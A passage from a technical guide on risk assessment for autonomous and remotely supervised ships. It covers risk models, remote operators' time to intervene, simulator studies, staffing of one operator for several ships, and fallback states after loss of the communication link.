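Fan, Montewka and Zhang (2022), in *A risk comparison framework for autonomous ships navigation*, used expert scores instead of probabilities. They started with 65 groundings near the western part of Shenzhen's port between 2007 and 2013, and reduced the causes to 15 failure modes, such as inadequate lookout and main engine failure. They then asked experts to score each one under manual, remote and autonomous control.

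The experts scored the failure from 1 to 10 on how often it occurs, how severe its effect is and how hard it is to detect. Dividing each score by 10 and multiplying the three gives a *risk priority number* between 0 and 1. The scores came from 27 questionnaires that participants filled in at a maritime conference in Gdynia in June 2019. Two thirds of the respondents were professors.

Because experts disagree, Fan and colleagues kept the lowest and highest score for each item and calculated an interval. In one example, three experts scored a crew's failure to anticipate nautical conditions from 3 to 8 for occurrence, 5 to 10 for severity and 3 to 8 for detection. Dividing these scores by 10 and multiplying them gives an interval from 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.045 to 0.8 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.64.

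To score a whole accident, they combined its failure modes according to how these depend on each other. One case was a high-speed craft with 131 passengers that hit a breakwater at 34 knots in a rain squall in 2007:

| Control mode | Lowest risk score | Highest risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.003 | 0.467 |
| Remote | 0.002 | 0.159 |
| Autonomous | 0.000 | 0.026 |

The three intervals overlap, and from the amount of overlap Fan and colleagues calculate a 75% chance that manual control is riskier than remote control and a 95% chance that it is riskier than autonomous control. Manual control was also the riskiest in most of the 65 cases. In three cases with extreme weather, including typhoons, the control mode made no difference.

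These numbers are rankings based on opinion, so an assessor should not treat 0.467 as three times the risk of 0.159. On the occurrence scale, a score of 5 means a failure every 168 to 720 hours, and a score of 4 means one every 720 to 4,320 hours. Moving from 5 to 4 makes the failure several times rarer but lowers the risk number by only a fifth.

The choice of accidents also biases the results against manual control. All 65 groundings involved conventional ships, so the accidents that crews prevented are missing here too. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that such data will hardly reveal failures new to autonomous ships.

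Their list of causes may be more useful than the scores because it shows how the causes of each failure mode change with who or what controls the ship. An inadequate lookout may result from a tiring watch schedule on a crewed ship, from too much trust in the data or a delayed link under remote control, and from a sensor failure or software bug under autonomous control. An assessor can add these causes to the inventory of controls.

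### How well older ship risk models fit autonomous ships

*Assessing Ship Risk Model Applicability to Marine Autonomous Surface Ships* (Thieme, Utne and Haugen, 2018) checked 64 models published since 2005 against nine criteria. The models estimate the risk of collisions, groundings or impacts with structures such as oil platforms.

| What the model should include | Models that fully include it |
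|---|---|
| Maintenance and reliability | 24 |
| Software and control algorithms | 21 |
| Communication with other ships and outside parties | 21 |
| Different operating modes | 14 |
| Design of displays and controls | 13 |
| Communication between operators | 12 |
| Different crew levels | 10 |
| Communication between ship and shore | 6 |
| Backup for failed functions | 6 |

Ten models met six or more criteria, but Thieme and colleagues considered none of them ready for direct use on autonomous ships. Twenty-one models met the software criterion, but that criterion was lenient, because a model could meet it by including the failure of navigation aids.

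Most of the models were built to estimate the risk in a particular waterway. Many of these multiply the probability that two ships are on a collision course by a *causation probability*, the chance that neither avoids the other. Analysts often take the causation probability from accident records. It combines the effects of everything the watchkeepers do into one number, so an assessor cannot remove one person's contribution.

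Three of the ten models did concern autonomous ships, including one from Jensen's thesis, the source of the B ZERO trees. Thieme and colleagues note that Jensen considered human factors only for the crewed ship and left out communication among shore staff. B ZERO partly filled the first gap by modelling the handover to a person, although that person is aboard.

According to Fan and colleagues, researchers have since used STPA to study changes between operating modes, and have estimated the collision risk between an autonomous ferry and crewed vessels in a city canal. Others have combined STPA with Bayesian networks to build risk models that run during a voyage.

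Methods for analysing human reliability have improved less. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) reports the views of 30 specialists who met in Dublin in August 2022. The specialists concluded that current methods for estimating human error often do not account enough for automation, and may suit simple, repetitive tasks that people will no longer perform. They recommended using new methods alongside existing ones, but said that industry still lacked clear criteria for deciding when it needs a new one.

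### Risk models that run during the voyage

Only six of the 64 models that Thieme and colleagues reviewed use real-time information, whereas a watchkeeper reassesses the risk throughout the watch. Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026) try to automate some of this reassessment in *Risk-Informed Path Planning* by putting a Bayesian network inside a route planner.

The planner builds many possible routes from short legs. At several points along each leg, it gives the network the predicted situation, including the water depth, the distance to shore, and how close another ship will come and when. The network returns the probability of each of five severity levels for a collision and for a grounding. The levels have weights of 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256, so one catastrophic outcome counts as much as four critical ones.

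For each type of accident, the planner multiplies the probabilities by the weights, adds the results and divides by 256. It then combines the two values into a risk index:

risk index = 1 − (1 − collision value) × (1 − grounding value)

The planner rejects any leg on which the index exceeds 0.15 at even one sampled point. Among the remaining routes, it searches for a short one with low accumulated risk and few sharp turns.

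Gezer and colleagues tested it in a simulated entry to the harbour of Kristiansund in Norway, with a ship modelled on a 36-metre research vessel. The planner had to produce each new route within about 17 seconds, the time the ship needs to travel 50 metres. Each risk calculation took about 0.19 milliseconds, so there was time for roughly 88,000 per route. The planner changed the route as another ship moved through the area.

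The index is far from a measured risk. If the limit of 0.15 were a literal probability, the ship could pass through a point with a 15% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a death or the loss of the ship. Gezer and colleagues chose the network's weights themselves, did not calibrate the network to accident data, and use its values only to compare situations.

A model like this could take over the part of a watchkeeper's judgement that weighs known hazards along possible routes and changes the plan as those hazards move. It relies on other systems to detect the hazards, so if the tracking software has discarded a fishing boat's echo, the network will rate the water ahead as safe. The planner also does not account for the collision regulations, so it may pass another ship on the wrong side. It assumes that other ships will hold their course and speed, so it would not allow for the turn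 that an officer might expect from a fishing boat hauling in its nets.

The planner can also use the network's results to map whether collision or grounding is the main source of risk at each place. Gezer and colleagues suggest sending this map to a remote control centre but have not tested whether it helps. It might let an operator who has just received an alert understand the situation sooner.

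### Which method to use, and how to combine them

In early design, when few reliable numbers exist, a structured hazard workshop followed by STPA is the most useful way to start. The workshop produces the list of hazards that STPA lacks. Bolbot and colleagues offer a suitable procedure, which they developed for an autonomous inland ship. The team goes through each phase of operation and each function with guidewords such as "no output" and "wrong input". Experts then rank the hazards, and the spread of their rankings shows where they disagree. The team can also use RBAT to rate the functions at this stage.

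Event and fault trees are usually the best choice for a numerical comparison of two crewing arrangements because a reviewer can check them line by line. The assessor should use the same structure and data for both arrangements except where the change in crew affects them. A Bayesian network is worth the extra work when one condition, such as fog or a busy operator, affects two or more safeguards. Otherwise it adds little, and the assessor has to fill its probability tables with guesses.

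STPA is the strongest of the three methods for finding unsafe interactions. The team should repeat it for each operating mode and each change between modes, since many problems between people and software arise during handovers.

The methods can also be combined. Thieme and colleagues describe a 2014 model by Tvedt of supply ships hitting offshore platforms. It uses an event tree for the accident sequence, fault trees for safeguard failures, and Bayesian networks for the human and organisational factors behind those failures. The model is not quantified, but its structure would suit an autonomous ship.

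On the freighter, STPA might show that the operator can hand back control before the fishing boat is clear. The assessor adds early handback as a branch of the event tree and uses a fault tree to set out its causes, such as a display that does not show which boats the software is tracking. A Bayesian network then raises the probability of early handback when a second ship needs attention. Some STPA findings cannot be given a credible probability. The assessor should keep these on the list, each with a design requirement and a named person responsible for it, because leaving them out of the calculation treats their probability as zero.

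## Testing whether a remote operator can intervene in time

The failure probability of 0.2 for the freighter's remote operator has so far been an assumption. An assessor can replace it with a measurement by timing operators at the displays they will use, but must first work out how much time the operators have.

### The time budget

An operator can prevent a collision only if:

time to detect + understand + decide + send the command + manoeuvre < time to impact

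Timing starts when the danger first becomes detectable, which may be well before anyone notices it. Suppose a freighter and another ship are 2 nautical miles apart and closing at 20 knots. They will meet in 2/20 of an hour, or 6 minutes. If the freighter needs 2.5 minutes to manoeuvre clear, 3.5 minutes remain for everything that must happen before the manoeuvre begins.

Whether that is enough depends heavily on the supervision arrangement. These times, in minutes, are illustrative:

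| Step | Active supervision | Passive supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Software recognises that it needs help and sends an alert | – | 1.0 |
| Operator notices | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Operator understands the situation | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Operator decides | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Operator takes control and the command reaches the ship | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **1.6** | **3.6** |

The active supervisor has 1.9 minutes to spare, but the passive supervisor is six seconds late, mostly because they have to wait for the alert and take an extra minute to work out what is happening.

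Even if the average response time is within the time budget, some responses will be too slow because operators vary. If operators take 3 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 minutes and a normal distribution, about 20% of responses will exceed 3.5 minutes. Shortening the average by half a minute reduces this to about 5%, the failure probability assumed for the officer on the bridge. Real response times usually have a longer tail of slow responses, so both percentages are probably too low. A ship at 20 knots travels only about 300 metres in half a minute, so detecting the other ship slightly further away could help as much as a lot of operator training.

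### How monitoring slows the response

Watching a ship that steers itself can lengthen every step in the budget. Øie and colleagues studied this in the second part of SAFEMASS, using an imagined case in which one bridge operator and one engine operator on shore supervised three identical, uncrewed 80-metre container ships sailing between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn. As in the first part, they calculated no probabilities.

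On detection, they worried most that the software would miss an object without raising an alarm while the bridge operator was looking at one of the other two ships. The operator also relies largely on the same data as the software. To do better than the software, the operator needs information that a person can interpret and the software cannot, such as a clear camera picture of the fishing boat's lights.

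Long quiet periods make problems harder to detect because operators' attention drifts. Too many alarms can have a similar effect, since operators who have dismissed dozens of unimportant ones may be slow to take the next one seriously. Overreliance on the software mainly delays the decision to intervene. An operator who has watched it avoid a hundred ships has good reason to expect it to avoid the next one, and may wait for it to turn until it is too late to intervene.

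Skill fade affects both the operator's decision and the manoeuvre. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects one operator to oversee several ships on long ocean passages. If the automation is mature, the operator will seldom need to intervene and may lose practical skills and "ship sense", a seafarer's feel for how the vessel is behaving. Better automation could therefore make the operator less reliable when the automation fails.

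Mode confusion means the operator is wrong about which control mode the ship is in. An operator might push the joystick while the navigation software still has control, then lose 20 seconds wondering why the ship does not turn. An operator responsible for three ships might also send a command meant for one ship to another.

An officer aboard feels the ship heel and hears the engine sound change, often before looking at the instruments. Øie and colleagues expect people ashore to have a weaker sense of speed, heading, stability and weather. Designers can restore some of these cues, for example by transmitting sound from the bridge, but motion is harder to reproduce.

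In *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, six people supervised simulated cargo ships from a prototype built on a full ship bridge system. The results suggest that perceptual limits can remain a problem even when every technical component is reliable. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies and finds that unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Tests should therefore focus on these moments, even though they make up a tiny part of an operator's working time.

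### An experiment with one and three ferries

The most detailed figures come from *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024). The study used a simulator in Trondheim with a virtual copy of *milliAmpere2*, a small autonomous passenger ferry that crosses a canal about 100 metres wide. The participants were 16 licensed navigators and 16 people who regularly played video games.

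The ferry could avoid one boat by itself but not two. When the first boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass, which left the ferry in the path of a second boat. The participant had to notice this, press a button to take manual control and steer clear with a joystick. Cheng and colleagues varied four conditions besides the participants' background:

- monitoring time before the incident: 5 or 30 minutes
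- workload: one ferry with fewer than ten other boats, or three ferries with fifteen
- time from the start of the hazard to the collision: 20 or 60 seconds
- a warning that the ferry needed help: on or off

With 60 seconds available, every participant took control before the collision. With 20 seconds, the results depended on the workload and the warning:

| Workload | Took control in time with a warning | Took control in time without a warning |
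|---|---|---|
| One ferry | 100% | 75% |
| Three ferries | 75% | 0% |

Each percentage, including the striking one for three ferries without a warning, is based on only a few trials. The three-ferry condition also had more traffic, so the number of ferries may not explain the whole difference.

Participants who took control in time did not always do it well. Cheng and colleagues called a takeover adequate only if both boats were still more than about 15 metres away, the combined length of the ferry and the boat. Their model puts the probability of an adequate takeover at 69% with 60 seconds and 20% with 20 seconds. Ten sessions ended in a collision before the participant took control, and another three ended in one afterwards. A test that measures only how long the operator takes to press the button would count those last three as successes.

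Experience made no significant difference. Boredom had little effect on its own, but in combination with the available time it affected how close the boats were when participants took control. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. Half an hour of monitoring made participants more bored but hardly affected their performance. They performed worse when they supervised three vessels, had little time or lacked decision support. Both papers draw on the same experimental programme in Trondheim, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

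### Captains called to the bridge

Captains of crewed ships already face a version of the takeover problem when the officer of the watch calls them to the bridge. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about such calls for *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025). They argue that, from the captain's point of view, the ship has been running autonomously until the call.

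The captains estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. That average is just within the freighter's 3.5 minutes. But nine of the 47 said they needed 5 minutes, and the longest estimate was 10, so at least 19% would have been too late. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

When they recalled their most stressful call, the captains said they had had about 8 minutes in total to deal with the danger, 2 minutes more than the freighter has in the example. They also judged how well other people and the equipment had helped them to take over:

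| Source of information in the most stressful call | Effective | Partly effective | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover from the officer of the watch | 27 | 9 | 1 |
| Bridge alarms and messages | 18 | 8 | 11 |

A remote operator who takes over from software must understand the situation from alarms, messages and displays alone. An officer handing over control can say "he was going to pass astern, but now he's turning", which few alarm systems could convey.

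A small group of volunteers reported these times from memory, and people tend to remember handling emergencies better than they did. The figures apply most directly to a ship with a crew aboard and an unattended bridge. A remote operator at a console doesn't have to climb the stairs from a cabin, but may have two other ships to monitor.

### How far the results carry over

The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to real ships than their size. Operators ashore will probably also do worse when they have less time, more ships and no warning, but the exact percentages are specific to an 8.4-metre ferry moving at 3 knots in a canal. A freighter's operator might have several minutes rather than 20 seconds. However, the ship would also respond far more slowly, and the operator would have to apply the collision regulations and perhaps talk to the other ship.

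People who play video games did as well as licensed navigators in the experiment, so researchers can probably use students and gamers in place of scarce professionals when testing reaction times and display layouts. The evidence is much weaker for testing how operators choose a manoeuvre in a busy shipping lane, because steering a small ferry away from two boats requires little of what a navigator learns at sea. With only 16 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

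Simulator results can overestimate or underestimate an operator's ability to intervene in time. Participants know that someone is watching them and that something will probably go wrong, so they are more alert than an operator in the tenth quiet hour of a night shift. Researchers can learn little about that tenth hour from thirty minutes of monitoring. However, participants have had much less practice with the equipment than a professional operator would have.

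Researchers are also testing professional mariners. At a June 2026 seminar of MEGURI 2040, a Japanese crewless ship programme, *Multi-vessel Monitoring* (Murai, 2026) described an experiment in which an experienced captain watched replayed voyages of four vessels while wearing an eye tracker and a heart sensor. This can show where a captain looks and how hard the work is, but it cannot measure a takeover because the captain has no control over the replayed vessels. *Monitoring of One Vessel* (Kato, 2026) described a companion experiment on the skills remote operators need to avoid collisions, which is also meant to lead to a training method.

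Fewer measurements come from real ships. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes the first time the Norwegian company Massterly supervised three ships at once from its remote operations centre: the container ship *Yara Birkeland* and the grocery distributor ASKO's *Marit* and *Therese*. According to Crew Mirror's *Massterly Achieves Simultaneous Supervision of Three Ships from Shore*, one technician managed all three on the first day, and the project's coordinator considered procedures and trust a bigger challenge than the technology.

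The trial shows that one person can supervise three working ships on an ordinary day, but it is much weaker evidence about emergencies. Krogness reports in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that in July 2026 *Marit* still had two people aboard who could take control.

Tests should also compare displays, including those for monitoring machinery. *Advancing maritime technology* (2024) argues that situation awareness matters beyond navigation, and compares two displays for monitoring an engine room from shore. The results of such studies are hard to compare because researchers measure different things. *A Systematic Analysis of Measurement Methods for Human Factors in Remote Shipping* (2026) calls for standard test procedures. Until these exist, an assessor should ask for the raw times and the definition of failure as well as the average score.

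### One operator with several ships

An operator who could otherwise respond in time may be busy helping another ship. Suppose one operator passively supervises six ships, each ship requests help 0.1 times an hour, and each request takes 10 minutes. Together the ships make 0.6 requests an hour, which take 6 minutes to handle, so the operator is busy 10% of the time. If requests arrive independently, about one in ten arrives while the operator is busy.

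A request that has to wait will wait between five and six minutes on average, which is longer than the freighter's whole 3.5 minutes. If every such request fails, and a free operator fails 10% of the time, the overall failure probability is:

*b* + (1 − *b*) × *p* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

Here *b* is the share of requests that find the operator busy and *p* is the failure probability of a free operator.

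| Ships per operator | Requests that find the operator busy | Overall failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 0.15 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 12 | 20% | 0.28 |

This calculation is useful for ruling out a bad staffing plan, but it should not be used to approve one because requests from different ships are often not independent.

#### Storms and shared faults

Suppose the average is still 0.1 requests per ship-hour, but half of all requests come in the 10% of hours with bad weather. During those hours each ship makes 0.5 requests an hour, so the operator is busy half the time. In good weather the operator is busy less than 6% of the time. Overall, about 28% of requests arrive while the operator is busy, instead of 10%. If requests also take twice as long in bad weather, the operator has 60 minutes of work every hour and may never catch up.

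Delays are worse when ships share a fault. If a faulty software update causes all six ships to request help at once, one gets it immediately and the others wait 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes. Five ships are then in trouble at the same time with nobody to help them. The long-term average would hardly reveal this, because five delayed requests are only about 0.1% of the roughly 5,250 the fleet makes each year.

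The simple model can overstate how much a second operator would help with the same six ships. If requests are independent, adding one reduces the share of requests that have to wait from one in ten to about one in 200. After the software fault, it reduces the number of ships waiting only from five to four.

Krogness describes a proposed remedy in which the shore crew's screens normally show only the most important information about each ship. When one ship has a problem, the screens switch to a full view of it. If several ships have problems at once, another remote crew takes over some of them. This can work if the other crew is free and its ships are not in the same storm or running the same faulty software. That crew also starts with no knowledge of the situation, so the assessor has to include the handover in the time budget.

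Øie and colleagues recommend strictly limiting how many ships may be under manual control at once and keeping an off-duty operator on call. They also suggest training the engine operator to supervise navigation when the bridge operator is occupied. An owner should treat simultaneous requests from every ship as a separate accident scenario, with its own frequency and safeguards. The safety case then includes what the ships do while they wait.

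There is little evidence on how many ships one person can handle. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* reports an exploratory experiment in which 13 participants, split into three groups, each monitored one, three or six vessels. Groups of four or five people are too small to establish a safe limit, though the experiment can suggest problems with a display.

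### Hoem's human-centred assessment

Simulator tests can cover only the scenarios that somebody has thought of. *Risk Assessment in the Design phase of Maritime Autonomous Ships* (Hoem, 2022) proposes a method for finding scenarios while the control centre is still a prototype. The method adapts the scenario analysis from CRIOP (Crisis Intervention and Operability Study), which the Norwegian oil and gas industry developed around 1990 to check control rooms.

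A small group of experts first chooses a few critical scenarios and draws each as a timeline, with a row for every person or system involved. The people who will do the job then go through each timeline in a workshop with designers, engineers, human factors specialists and managers. At each event that involves the operator, they ask what could go wrong and whether the operator can notice the event, interpret it, plan a response and carry it out. They record each problem as a *weak point*, check which existing safeguards deal with it and propose improvements.

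For the freighter, the timeline might begin when the fishing boat's lights first appear on camera. A few seconds later, the tracking software discards the radar echo as clutter. Workshop participants would then ask what the operator sees at that moment. If the display shows a discarded echo as empty water, that is a weak point, and one remedy would be to show discarded echoes faintly. An experienced operator might object that this would fill the screen with clutter in rough seas, and it is better to hear that objection before anyone builds the display.

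Hoem tried the method on a prototype control interface for an autonomous city ferry. The method is qualitative because Hoem thinks the risk of these ships cannot be estimated accurately while there is so little data. It is meant to improve the design, whereas many risk assessments only check a finished design against a target. Hoem says the method needs further testing.

Hoem is probably right about the risk of a whole ship, but researchers can measure the narrower chance that an operator misses a particular deadline. Assessors can combine the two approaches by taking scenarios from the workshop and timing them in the simulator. The workshop's timeline already shows the order of events, so they can add the measured times to it and see which step uses up the available time.

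### Turning test results into a failure probability

Before the tests begin, the assessor has to define failure, for example as passing within a set distance of another ship. Operators should supervise the planned number of ships during the tests, which should take place at realistic points in their shift. They should not know when an incident will occur, and some scenarios must have no alert.

The assessor then needs traffic data for the route, to weight the results by how often dangerous encounters leave each amount of time to intervene. In the ferry experiment, participants supervising three ferries without a warning always failed when they had 20 seconds and never failed when they had 60. If one dangerous encounter in ten leaves 20 seconds and the rest leave 60, the failure probability is 0.1. On a route where half leave only 20 seconds, the same people with the same equipment would have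 a failure probability of 0.5.

The number of trials limits what an owner can claim. To support a failure probability with 95% confidence, the owner needs at least this many:

| Claimed failure probability | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 93 |

These figures assume independent trials, but thirty trials with one talented operator mostly measure that operator's performance. If the trials did not include requests from other ships, the assessor must also use the formula above to add the chance that the operator is busy.

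For a method such as RBAT, which credits an operator without using a probability, the tests can show which kind of supervision is realistic. Øie and colleagues adapted a scale of monitoring levels from an international standard:

| Level | Where the operator is | Delay before the operator can take control |
|---|---|---|
| RM0 | Nobody is monitoring | No operator is available |
| RM1 | In the control room, perhaps away from the console | Longer |
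| RM2 | At or near the console, with short breaks in monitoring | Fairly short |
| RM3 | Monitoring all the time | Close to zero |

Only RM3 clearly matches active supervision. An assessor should credit active supervision only if operators find the danger without an alert while supervising as many ships as they will in service. If they succeed only after an alert, the assessor can credit passive supervision, but only for failures that reliably trigger an alert. If they are too late even with an alert, they should get no credit for that scenario. The operators who had three ferries and 20 seconds to intervene would get no credit for active supervision. They still failed a quarter of the time with a warning, so crediting them with passive supervision would also be hard to justify.

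### Could shore operators do better than a tired crew?

The comparison so far has favoured the officer on the bridge, whose assumed failure probability was 0.05. Real officers can be tired, alone and busy with paperwork. The crew of the container feeder in the first part of SAFEMASS would work 12-hour shifts. According to the formula that Bridges and colleagues use, working more than four of these shifts in a row makes a human error ten times as likely.

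An operator ashore can sleep at home after an eight-hour shift, away from the ship's motion. Krogness points out that the work fits better with family life and is open to people who could not work aboard, such as wheelchair users, which should make recruitment easier. Operators at a control centre can also call in a colleague and practise rare emergencies in a simulator every month. Good cameras may show a fishing boat that a tired officer would miss in the dark.

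But working ashore isn't necessarily restful. In the second part of SAFEMASS, one bridge operator and one engine operator are on duty, and Øie and colleagues add only two more people for round-the-clock operation. With two people sharing each post, each works 12 hours a day, like the crew of the container feeder. Half of those hours are at night, and the operators watch three ships instead of one.

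Having one crew watch several ships could easily cancel out the benefit of rest, and the usual business case for moving a crew ashore depends on that arrangement. In the ferry experiment, the probability of failing to take control in time, averaged over the test conditions, was 0.31 with three ferries and 0.06 with one, about a fivefold difference. The factor of ten for fatigue comes from a formula for process plants, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the effects may be of similar size.

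An owner can also combine the two by keeping somebody aboard as a backup. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, assumed this arrangement when it studied the risks of steering inland vessels from shore with the wheelhouse unattended. The boatmaster aboard stays responsible for the vessel and must be able to take back control at any time, mainly to deal with emergencies.

A well-rested operator who watches one ship with good displays could plausibly match or outperform a tired officer. The evidence does not support the same claim for an operator with three or six ships, especially when the software gives no warning. An owner who wants to make that claim should run the same scenarios with officers and with remote operators, both near the end of their usual run of shifts. Each remote operator should watch as many ships as they will in service.

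## Deciding what the ship does when nobody intervenes

An operator who is too late, busy with another ship or cut off from the freighter may still be able to help later if the ship acts sensibly in the meantime. Designers have to decide in advance what the ship will do. IMO calls this plan the *fallback response*. It covers entering a fallback state, staying in it safely and eventually recovering from it. Loss of the communication link is a good first case because it removes the remote operator from every function at once.

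### The first minutes after the link fails

The right response to a lost link depends on who was steering. If it was the remote operator, nobody is steering and the ship needs a fallback state immediately. If it was the navigation software, the ship has lost only its supervisor. In the earlier freighter calculation, having no supervisor raised collisions from 0.04 to 0.2 a year, or about one extra collision per 55,000 hours without a link if the risk is spread evenly over the year. Stopping for an hour in a busy shipping lane could easily be more dangerous than continuing for an hour unsupervised.

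Designers also have to set how long the ship waits after losing contact before it enters a fallback state. At 12 knots, the freighter would cover about 430 metres if its software treated the link as failed after 10 seconds without a signal from shore, then tried a backup link for a minute. A shorter wait would reduce that distance, but the ship would also stop for every brief dropout, and each needless stop endangers the ship behind. The wait should be close to zero while an operator is steering in a harbour, and it can be longer in open water under autonomous navigation.

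*A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes two options for a small remotely operated boat that loses its link to the operator. The boat can stop and drift with the wind and tide, or carry on and risk a collision or grounding. One suggested remedy is an AI program that controls the boat while the link is down, but the assessor must then test that program too.

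Chapter 17 of the MASS Code covers connectivity. IMO wants owners to set link requirements for each voyage phase and mode of operation, and to monitor the link against them. The link should keep its full capacity after any single failure. If capacity still falls, the most important data should go first, in the order set out in the concept of operations. The ship should enter a fallback state if the loss makes this necessary. The chapter gives no figures for acceptable delay or waiting time, so the owner has to propose them and the flag administration (the authority of the state where the ship is registered) has to judge them.

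A global outage of the Starlink satellite network in August 2025 revealed a single point of failure in the US Navy's uncrewed vessels. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the outage left two dozen vessels bobbing off California and halted a test for almost an hour. In tests that April, Starlink had struggled to carry the data for several boats and flying drones at once. A second Starlink terminal helps if the first one breaks, but a ship needs a different network to stay connected during a Starlink outage. The August outage also cut off the whole fleet at once, which is the worst case for a control centre that expects to help one ship at a time.

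Few hazard analyses closely examine the communication link between ship and shore. Neurohr and colleagues cite a review in which STPA was the only method that researchers had applied with explicit attention to this link.

### A worked fallback chain

In the RBAT method description, Kvinnesland and colleagues give an example of a chain with eight steps. The right-hand column below is an inference from their descriptions:

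| Step | Action | Possible without the normal link? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Navigation system makes an evasive manoeuvre | Yes |
| 2 | Navigation system holds the ship in position (station keeping) | Yes |
| 3 | Operator sets heading and speed, and the navigation system follows | No |
| 4 | Operator orders station keeping | No |
| 5 | Automation idles the thrusters and waits for the operator | Yes |
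| 6 | Operator steers by joystick through a backup controller aboard | No |
| 7 | Operator controls each thruster through a second backup controller | No |
| 8 | Operator shuts down the thrusters and prepares for anchoring or towing | Only over a separate last-resort channel |

Five of the eight steps need a person ashore with a working connection. If the link fails, the ship can only hold its position and then drift. Kvinnesland and colleagues intend the ship to drift with idle thrusters only briefly, until the operator takes further action. An owner who wants the sequence to cover link loss should therefore add automatic anchoring. IMO asks that anchoring gear work autonomously or remotely during fallback states, and asks the same for emergency towing gear if there is no other way to deploy it rapidly.

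A long chain of steps gives little protection if nothing triggers it. If the tracking software misses a fishing boat, the ship is still fully controllable and its systems report no problem. Kvinnesland and colleagues consider at most the first four steps relevant to such navigation failures. The last four matter when the ship has clearly lost control, for example after losing all position data. Even then, a single fault, such as excessive traffic on the ship's data network, might disable several of them.

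The list of fallback states is modelled on crewed vessels with dynamic positioning, in which a computer uses thrusters to keep the ship in place. A freighter with one propeller and a rudder cannot do this in a crosswind. Its first fallback state might have to be steaming slowly into the wind, which needs sea room and a working lookout.

*Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) proposes a backup processor that monitors the main one. If the main processor stops sending data at the required rate or gives dangerous commands, the backup cuts its power, alerts the control station and takes the vessel to the nearest safe pickup point. The backup runs simpler software, so it should share fewer faults with the main program. However, it will still miss the fishing boat if it relies on the same list of radar targets. The pickup point also has to be in the voyage plan before departure, because the Code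 does not let the navigation system change the plan without the master's approval.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models, which interpret images and text, as a more capable first step between an alert and the operator's takeover. The model receives a camera image with several short routes drawn on the water and either chooses one or tells the boat to hold position. The operator can override it at any moment. The method is meant for hazards that a collision-avoidance program would not recognize, such as divers marked by a warning flag.

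On 40 harbour scenes, the system agreed with human judgements better than simple geometric rules did, and it kept the boat further away in scenes with a fire. Models that answered in under 10 seconds retained most of the understanding of slower ones. A test on the water demonstrated the whole sequence up to the operator's takeover. Forty scenes are too few to show that the probability of failure is low. A system that relies only on cameras will also be weakest at night and in fog.

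### Why stopping is not always safe

Car engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the condition a vehicle enters after a failure. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites work that distinguishes this from a safe state, because the remaining risk "may exceed the accepted risk threshold". A car stopped in a motorway lane is one example. A ship poses a further difficulty because it drifts after stopping.

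Suppose the freighter loses propulsion 3 nautical miles upwind of a shoal. The current carries it towards the shoal at 0.5 knots, and a 30-knot wind adds 5% of its own speed, or 1.5 knots. These figures are illustrative, since the effect of wind depends on the hull and the load:

time to grounding = distance / (current + 0.05 × wind speed) = 3 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 1.5 hours

A tug 20 miles away that makes 10 knots needs two hours to arrive and perhaps another half hour to connect a line, by which time the freighter has been aground for an hour. In a 10-knot wind, the freighter would drift at only 1 knot and ground after three hours, so the tug would be in time.

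If the freighter can still hold its position and its batteries last 1.5 hours, it takes three hours to run aground, even in the strong wind. The tug then has half an hour to spare if somebody calls it as soon as the ship enters its first fallback state, but waiting until the batteries are nearly empty would use up that margin. The control centre should therefore treat a loss of contact with the ship as a reason to call for help.

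Anchoring might save the ship without a tug. If the water is shallow enough only within a mile of the shoal, the drifting freighter reaches that depth after an hour and has 30 minutes left for the anchor to hold. Other states have limits too:

| State | What it needs | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Station keeping | Position data, thrusters, power | Strong wind or current, empty batteries |
| Backup joystick control | Link, backup controller, an operator with a usable picture | Another link failure |
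| Drifting | Sea room and little traffic | A shoal, a structure or another ship |
| Anchored | Suitable depth and seabed, a working release | A dragging anchor |
| Being towed | A tug and a way to attach the line without a crew | A broken line, heavy weather |

Kvinnesland and colleagues want the assessment team to record such limits for every state, along with the voyage phases in which the ship can use it. In a 30-knot wind, the freighter drifts at 2 knots and the tug needs 2.5 hours, so the operational envelope should allow drifting only when the ship is at least 5 miles from the shoal.

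### What the MASS Code requires of a fallback state

Under section 8.4 of the Code's second part, a ship that leaves its operational envelope should enter a predefined fallback state and be able to notify its crew and remote operators. The response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment until normal operation resumes. Designers have to define, in testable form, how the ship enters and leaves each state. If the ship goes beyond its fallback states, contingency plans apply.

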